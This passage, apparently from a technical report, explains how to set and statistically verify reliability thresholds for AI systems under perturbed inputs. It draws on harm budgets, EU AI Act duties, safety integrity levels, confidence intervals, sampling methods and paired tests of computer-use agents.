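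The method has two safeguards that would also suit a limit based on typing errors. The evaluator chooses the confidence limit using one set of cases and tests it on another, so that a lucky choice doesn't count as success. The arrangement then qualifies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. If nobody has measured the reviewers' success rate, READY reports the minimum rate they would need for the arrangement to qualify, and someone can then check whether they meet it.

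### Separate limits for severe failures

A success rate counts every failure equally. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it often fails in harmless ways. A company can deal with this by setting separate requirements for the overall success rate and for severe failures.

CCPO is a way of training agents to use costly models sparingly. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on the costs and benefits of agents, describes it as minimising cost subject to both a reliability threshold and a limit on catastrophic failures. But the method's own paper, *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't support this description. The problem it solves has one reliability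 constraint, which makes no distinction between severe and minor errors.

Even that constraint differs from a required success rate. The method combines a cheap language model with an expensive one and can return several answers to a question. It counts a question as a success if the right answer is among those returned, or if neither model produced the right answer at any point. With a target of 90%, it reached 90.2% on a test of questions that require several steps of reasoning, and returned 2.35 answers per question on average. This may be useful to someone who can choose between the answers, but it doesn't show that the system gets 90% of questions right.

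READY comes closer to what Liu and Li describe. Besides setting the reliability target, it lets a company limit the harm from failures. The company can cap the probability of a specified severe event, for example at one in 100,000 requests. Or it can cap the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% (the conditional value at risk). The second option suits losses that vary in size, because under the first, a severe loss of £50,000 counts the same as one of £5 million.

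For the insurance company, the two requirements would be at most 10,000 mistakes of any kind a year and at most one serious harm a year. A system that met the first requirement could easily fail the second. If it got 96% of requests right and one in 400 of its failures did serious harm, it would cause ten serious harms a year. Improving its answers to questions about opening hours would raise its success rate without preventing any of these harms.

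### Who bears the harm

The harm calculation adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. In the original operating profile, 7% of requests are at tiers 3 to 5, but they account for 27% of A's failures. Some of the people who send these requests may be dyslexic, have a tremor or be writing in a second language. A customer who sends 20 requests a year would get about five wrong answers from A if the requests are at tier 4, and fewer than one if they are clean.

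Choosing A over B would therefore result in 2,920 fewer mistakes a year overall, but 490 more at tiers 3 to 5. A company could reasonably decide that this is worth it, especially if it sends those requests to staff. But the customers who lose by the choice have no say in it, and the company saves money either way. A minimum success rate for every tier, in addition to the overall one, would protect these customers, but it would also rule out systems that are better for most customers.

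Agents can also create work for reviewers. Liu and Li observe that current agent evaluations don't measure whether a cheaper agent merely shifts work to the people who check its output. The harm calculation also leaves this work out. It assumes the company has a reviewer who catches nine failures in ten, but doesn't include the effort of reading 100,000 proposed changes a year that carefully.

### What the EU AI Act requires

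The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on what a system is for. It includes systems that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, or that set prices for life or health insurance. A system that only answers customers' questions would probably fall outside it.

The European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout each system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". Before the system goes on the market, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They must also consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

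The article gives neither a success rate nor a method for calculating one. The harm calculation is one way to fill this gap, because it connects a probabilistic threshold to a judgement about acceptable risk. The word "prior" would also make it hard for a provider to show that it had complied if it had fitted its threshold to a curve it had already measured.

Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people, a description that fits typing errors well. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Again, the law gives no number and doesn't specify how much accuracy a system may lose under perturbation.

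These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation. The regulation also changed the law on machinery and civil aviation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the regulation moved machinery to a sectoral approach because applying the machinery rules and the AI Act together could create overlaps.

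Technical standards are supposed to provide the detail that the Act leaves out. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed to write them but missed their original 2025 deadline, and the delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness. The second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which are used to try to prove that no change within a given range will alter a network's output in an unwanted way. Neither part specifies how much robustness is enough.

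### Safety integrity levels and the aviation target

Older safety standards do give numbers. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, with higher levels for more dangerous hazards.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
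|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act. The left-hand scale is for systems that rarely have to act, like the emergency shutdown. The right-hand scale is for systems that act often or all the time, like the controls that keep a machine's speed within safe limits.

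For large passenger aircraft, the target is stricter still. Each potentially catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The official guidance bases this number on past accident rates. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and about a tenth of these were due to the aircraft's systems. New designs were to be no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share of that limit.

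This is the harm calculation in another form. The regulators started from an accident rate they would tolerate and divided it among the ways an accident could happen. They openly treated the figure of 100 as an assumption, and the target would have been different if they had assumed 50 or 1,000.

### Whether these rates apply to perturbed tests

The 99.9% success rate required for unreviewed changes to a customer's cover allows one failure in 1,000, which is on the boundary between safety integrity levels 2 and 3 in the left-hand column. That match alone doesn't justify reading a safety integrity level off a performance curve.

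There is a reasonable case for the connection. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat a language model as software that works on demand, with each task as one demand, and point out that standards for nuclear protection systems use the probability of failure on demand. On this view, that probability is 1 minus the success rate weighted by the operating profile, so System A's 94.4% success rate is a 5.6% probability of failure per demand. At the company's average of about 11.4 requests an hour, this is about 0.64 failures an hour. Using the same units as other engineers would make it easier to combine an AI system's failure rate with those of the equipment around it.

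But the units alone don't make the levels comparable. An emergency shutdown with one demand a year and a failure probability of one in 1,000 would fail about once every thousand years. The insurance company's system has 100,000 demands a year, so with the same failure probability it would fail 100 times a year. The right-hand column therefore applies to it. Even if we count as dangerous only the one failure a year that does serious harm, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than ten times the upper limit for level 1. To get below that limit, the system would need a success rate of about 99.99%.

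Perturbed tests also differ from demands in real use. An evaluator chooses how many requests to test at each tier, so the raw average over a test isn't the failure rate real customers would see. Weighting by the operating profile corrects the mixture of tiers, but the artificial errors within each tier may still be easier or harder to handle than the ones people make. If an attacker chooses the perturbation, there may be no stable profile, because the attacker can keep using whichever change works. Converting a curve from adversarial attacks into a failure rate per demand therefore requires an assumption about how often people will attack.

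Engineers also don't usually establish such rates for software by testing alone. For airliner software, the severity of a possible failure determines how thoroughly developers have to specify, review and test the program, and the safety analysis doesn't assign the program a failure probability. IEC 61508 likewise relies mostly on prescribed development methods for software. Those methods require developers to state what each part of the program should do and check that it does so, which is hardly possible for the billions of learned numbers in a language model. One could therefore argue for relying more on measured failure rates, since there is less other evidence, or for not using such a model where the higher levels apply.

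Engineers often use redundant components to reach very low failure rates, but this works best if the components fail independently. Suppose the company lets a change go ahead only when systems A and B agree. At tier 5, A fails on 49% of requests and B fails on 30%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 15% of requests. If B failed only on requests where A also failed, both would fail on 30%. Two language models trained on similar text may well share many failures, so the company should test both on the same requests and count how often they fail together.

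On balance, the method behind these standards carries over to AI systems much better than the numbers do. The insurance company can start from the harm it will tolerate, as the aviation regulators did, and express the result per request. It shouldn't use a performance curve to claim a safety integrity level, and if it calculates that it needs a 99.9% success rate, it will need thousands of tests to show that a system reaches it.

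## How many tests it takes to place a threshold

A breaking point is an estimate, because it depends on which requests the evaluator happened to use. System A got 186 of 200 requests right with two typing errors per 100 characters. With another 200 requests, it might have got 180 or 191. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, which show how far each result could plausibly be from the success rate with unlimited testing.

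| Tier | Typing errors per 100 characters | A, % right | A, 95% interval | B, % right | B, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96 | 92–98 | 92 | 87–95 |
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 91–97 | 92 | 87–95 |
| 2 | 2 | 93 | 89–96 | 91 | 86–94 |
| 3 | 4 | 88 | 83–92 | 90 | 85–93 |
| 4 | 8 | 74 | 68–80 | 85 | 79–89 |
| 5 | 16 | 51 | 44–58 | 70 | 63–76 |

The harm calculation set a required level of 90% for simple questions. By the measured rates, A meets this level through tier 2 and B through tier 3. If the company instead requires the lower end of the interval to reach 90%, A passes only through tier 1, and B doesn't pass even on clean requests, so it has no reliability threshold.

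A company that goes by the measured rate may approve a system that isn't good enough. A system with a true rate of 89% will get at least 180 of 200 requests right more than a third of the time. Going by the lower bound makes this mistake much rarer, but it also rejects many good systems. Under that rule, a system needs at least 189 right answers, and one with a true rate of 93% gets that many only about a quarter of the time. System A passed tier 1 with 190 right answers.

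The measured rate may be good enough for questions about opening hours, but the lower bound is safer for changes to a customer's cover. More tests reduce both risks. If A's true rate at tier 2 is 93%, testing it on about 720 requests would give it an 80% chance of passing on the lower bound.

The intervals also give a rough range for each threshold. Straight lines joining the lower ends of A's intervals cross 90% at 1.4 errors per 100 characters, and lines joining the upper ends cross it at 4.6, so A's threshold, estimated at 3.2, could lie anywhere between those values. B's range is wider, from zero to 7.3 errors, because its curve is nearly flat around 90%, and a small change in the curve's height moves the crossing point a long way. The estimated thresholds of 3.2 for A and 4 for B are therefore no evidence that B tolerates more errors than A.

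### Calculating the intervals

The table uses Wilson intervals. If p is the measured success rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The textbook formula is simpler, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it fails on small tests. If a system gets all 20 questions right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the system's true success rate is certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for results scored right or wrong.

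Narrow intervals require many tests. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) calculates how many for an interval closely related to the Wilson interval. At a success rate of 90%, an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points takes 145 tests, and one of plus or minus 2.5 points takes 562.

### Tests without a failure

For very high required levels, it is easier to ask how many tests in a row a system must pass. If its true success rate is p, it passes n independent tests with probability pⁿ. To show a rate of at least p with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough tests that a system just below p would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

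n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

| Required level | Failure-free tests at one tier | At all six tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 174 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,794 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 17,970 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | about 1.8 million |

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of high reliability. For example, passing each of ReliabilityBench's 20 tasks once would show only that the success rate is above 86%.

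These numbers are the minimum, and a system that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. A system with a true success rate of 99.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it must fail only about once in 6,000 requests. The evaluator can allow some failures by planning a longer test. For a required level of 99%, one failure is acceptable in 473 tests and two in 628. But the evaluator must choose the length in advance. If they repeat the 299-test version until the system passes, a system at 99% has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

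An evaluator who tests six tiers has six chances to approve an inadequate one by luck. The evaluator can limit this risk by starting with the mildest tier and stopping at the first one that doesn't pass. Approving any inadequate tier would then require passing the mildest inadequate one by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

If the company needs 99% only on average over its operating profile, it can draw 299 requests at random from real use. About three of them would be at tier 5, so the company would learn almost nothing about performance on the most heavily damaged messages.

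The answer key has to be more reliable than the system. If 1% of the stored answers are wrong, even a perfect system has a 95% chance of at least one apparent failure in 299 tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) warns that when models reach about 95% on a test, people tend to blame the remaining errors on the answer key, which may hide real failures. Someone therefore has to read every apparent failure to determine whether the system or the answer key is wrong.

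### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Kim, Gu and colleagues try to reduce these numbers in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML. ("Five nines" means 99.999%.) They turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, producing about 100,000 versions of each. They then had three fairly small models answer each version several times, and scored each model's most common answer.

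The failures clustered in particular versions of each problem. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures came from recipes with one part water, where the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason.

The method uses this clustering to find failures faster:

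1. Draw versions of a problem at random, test the model on them and note which ones it fails.
2. Make the names and numbers from the failed versions more likely, and draw again. Kim and colleagues did this for ten rounds.
3. Mix in some draws from the original, even distribution, so that no version becomes impossible.
4. Estimate the failure rate, correcting for the uneven draws.

The correction is

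failure rate ≈ the average of f × P/Q over all tests

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, P is the chance of drawing that version under the original distribution, and Q is the chance of drawing it under the new one. If the search makes a version five times as likely, each failure on it counts as a fifth of a failure.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template and 16 answers per problem, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than sampling evenly for an equally narrow interval. This was its largest saving. With four answers per problem on the same template, it saved almost no tests. On all the other templates, the saving was at most 17-fold and usually less than tenfold. The paper counts 16 answers to a problem as one test, so the model has to generate more answers than the number of tests suggests.

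The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues measured was about 0.017% (99.98% success), despite their paper's title. Where they saw no failures, they report an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.00053%, based on a million draws. But the draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they aren't independent tests. If each problem counts once, the limit is about ten times higher.

Kim and colleagues didn't try the method on perturbed inputs, but it could carry over if the evaluator can describe each perturbed request by a list of settings, such as the type of request, the kind of typing error and the word it damages. It would save tests if failures clustered on, say, errors in product names, but few if failures depended on chance combinations of words and errors.

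Even then, it would help mainly at the mild tiers, because A already fails a quarter of requests at tier 4 and ordinary sampling measures that well enough. The evaluator would also have to repeat the search at each tier, because the errors that cause failures may differ between tiers. For a company, P should be the distribution of real requests rather than an even one. If the search misses a cluster, the estimate may be too low and its interval too narrow.

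Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a model answers only once, because random errors then blur the clusters. Most customer service systems would answer each request once.

### Several versions of one task

So far, every test has been a different request. If the evaluator instead writes 40 requests and makes five misspelled versions of each, they have 200 tests but much less information than 200 different requests would give. A system that doesn't know the refund policy will probably fail all five versions of a question about it.

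The loss depends on how similar the results are within each request. With B versions per request and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of tests is

effective n = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

With a correlation of 0.5, 200 tests give about as much information as 67 independent ones. The lower bound for A at tier 1 would then drop from 91% to 87%, and A would no longer pass at that tier. When no test fails, the worst case is that all versions of a request succeed or fail together. An evaluator who records 300 successes on 60 requests in five versions each would then have the equivalent of only 60 independent successes, which is enough to show 95% reliability but not the 99% that 300 independent successes would show.

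Such corrections can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. Cutting the number of tests to about a ninth would triple the width of an interval.

Resampling avoids the need to estimate the correlation. The evaluator draws 40 requests at random from the 40 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each one, including those from every tier if the same requests appear at each. They then redraw the curve and find its breaking point. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the breaking points form an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests models with six paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions for the same reason.

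Resampling doesn't work for tests that are very small or have no failures. If a system never failed, no resample will contain a failure, and the interval will have no width. Anglin fixes this by adding an imaginary group with one success and one failure before resampling. With this fix and about 30 texts from each of 20 people, resampling only the people gave intervals that contained the true value 91.7% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Resampling each person's texts as well raised this to 94.7%.

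### Dips and recoveries

Some evaluators, including Golsefid, treat the first tier that scores below the required success rate as the breaking point, but that tier may have scored low by chance. Suppose a system's true success rate is 91% at all six tiers and the required success rate is 90%. With 200 independent tests per tier, each tier has about a 26% chance of scoring below 90%, so the chance that at least one does is about 84%. More tiers make a false breaking point more likely. The evaluator can guard against this by retesting the first low tier with new requests.

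Another remedy is monotone regression, which fits the closest curve that never changes direction. Toxicologists use it because more of a poison should do more harm. *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions* (2016) includes data on rats that breathed air with 0, 62.5, 125 or 250 parts per million (ppm) of an industrial chemical. Of the 50 rats at each dose, 1, 9, 8 and 14 developed lung cancer. The drop from 9 to 8 is almost certainly chance, and monotone regression removes it by averaging the two groups, which gives both a risk of 17%.

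This creates a flat stretch between 62.5 and 125 ppm, and *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) reports that estimates are poor on such stretches. Its method replaces the flat stretch with a single point in the middle, here 17% at 93.75 ppm. If straight lines join the points, the risk reaches 10% at 33 ppm with ordinary monotone regression and at 50 ppm with the centred version.

The assumption that performance never recovers as perturbation increases is sometimes false for AI systems. The frosted-glass blur, for example, did more damage at a low level than at higher ones. Suppose a system scores 95, 84, 93 and 80% at four increasing tiers, with 200 tests each. Monotone regression replaces the middle two scores with their average, 88.5%. If the required level is 85%, the system then passes at the second tier, where it scored 84%. A nine-point rise is unlikely to be chance with 200 tests per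 tier, so the evaluator should look for its cause before smoothing the scores.

### The benchmark dose

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they decide how much exposure to a chemical is safe. They choose a small increase in risk, often 10%, and fit a curve to the results of animal tests. The dose at which the curve reaches that increase is the benchmark dose. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014) explains that they then use only the lower confidence limit of this dose, because they aim to protect people's health.

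One way to find the limit is to simulate many new experiments from the fitted curve, fit a curve to each and calculate the benchmark dose from each curve. The lower limit is the value that 95% of these doses exceed. An evaluator can do the same with typing errors. By the rough method used earlier, the lower limit for A is 1.4 errors per 100 characters, and a cautious company would use that figure instead of 3.2.

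This rule gives developers a reason to test more, because more tests usually raise the lower limit. Under a rule that accepts every tier with no statistically significant drop from the baseline, a developer could make a system look more robust by testing it less. As with the human-tolerated ranges, smaller tests tend to give wider ranges.

Both the benchmark dose and its limit depend on the fitted curve, as *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models* (2014) points out for low doses. The choice of curve also matters at high success rates. Suppose a system gets 90% of requests right with eight errors per 100 characters and 50% with 16. Two common S-shaped curves, the logistic and the cumulative normal, can both pass through these points when errors are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

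| Success rate | Errors, by the logistic curve | Errors, by the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| 99.9% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 99.999% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The curves agree between the tested points, but at 99.999% they differ by a factor of almost four. Toxicologists sometimes average several curves, giving more weight to those that fit better. Averaging reflects the uncertainty better than picking one curve, but it can't show which curve is right where there are no data. A company that needs 99.9% has to test at the mild intensities where it hopes to find that rate.

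### Placing tests near the threshold

The evaluator of system A used 400 of 1,200 requests on tiers 4 and 5, where 50 each would have been enough to show that A falls short of 90%. They could instead have started with 50 requests at each of the six tiers, then sent 450 new ones at each of tiers 2 and 3, for the same total. If A again got 93% right at tier 2, the lower bound from the new requests alone would be 90.3%, and A would pass a tier that it failed with the even spread.

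When an evaluator can vary intensity in small steps, they can adjust it after every test. Psychologists use this method, called a staircase, in hearing tests. The evaluator makes the perturbation slightly stronger after each success and much weaker after each failure. If each decrease is nine times as large as each increase, the tests settle around the intensity at which the system succeeds 90% of the time.

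Staircases work only if performance falls steadily, since they could settle on one side of a dip and miss the other side. Two batches are usually more practical for AI systems, which can answer hundreds of requests at once. With either method, the evaluator shouldn't stop as soon as the lower bound passes 90%, because checking after every test gives an inadequate system many chances to pass by luck.

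### Paired tests of computer-use agents

An evaluator can test whether a perturbation has any effect by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the results task by task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that operate a desktop computer. The agents attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, three times each. The researchers then replaced two of each task's three runs with runs on desktops with different cursor sizes, dock positions, icons and time zones. One of these two desktops also had a different wallpaper.

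They counted a task as reliably solved if all three runs succeeded. To compare the two conditions, they used McNemar's test, which ignores tasks whose status didn't change:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of tasks the agent solved reliably only in the perturbed condition, and c is the number it solved reliably only in the baseline. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The researchers also tested the change in the number of successes per task, so that a drop from two successes to one would count.

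| Agent | Reliably solved, baseline | Reliably solved, perturbed | Net change in tasks (b − c) | Average change in successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | −20 | −0.080 |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | −10 | −0.033 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | −1 | +0.025 |

Only Claude's changes were significant. Without pairing, even those would not have been significant, because a drop from 61.2 to 55.7% between two separate sets of 361 tasks is only about 1.5 standard errors. Pairing helps because most of the variation in such scores comes from differences in task difficulty, and both conditions contain the same tasks. For other kinds of score, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent method, in which the evaluator takes the difference on each task and divides the standard deviation of these differences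 by √n to get the standard error.

GPT-5's figures are slightly inconsistent, because its two success rates imply a net loss of 14 tasks, not ten. The 45.4% is probably slightly too high, since the study's other comparisons with the same baseline fit a rate of about 44.3%.

The design also understates the effect of the perturbation, because one of the three "perturbed" runs was an ordinary baseline run. Claude's average success rate fell by 2.7 points over all three runs. If the whole loss came from the two runs that were perturbed, their success rates fell by an average of about four points.

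The new desktops may still have affected GPT-5's performance, since its loss of ten tasks could be real but too small for this test to confirm. To find a breaking point rather than just a significant drop, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues would need ordered tiers, such as a cursor that grows in steps, and a required level of performance. Running 361 tasks three times at each of six tiers would take 6,498 task runs per agent.
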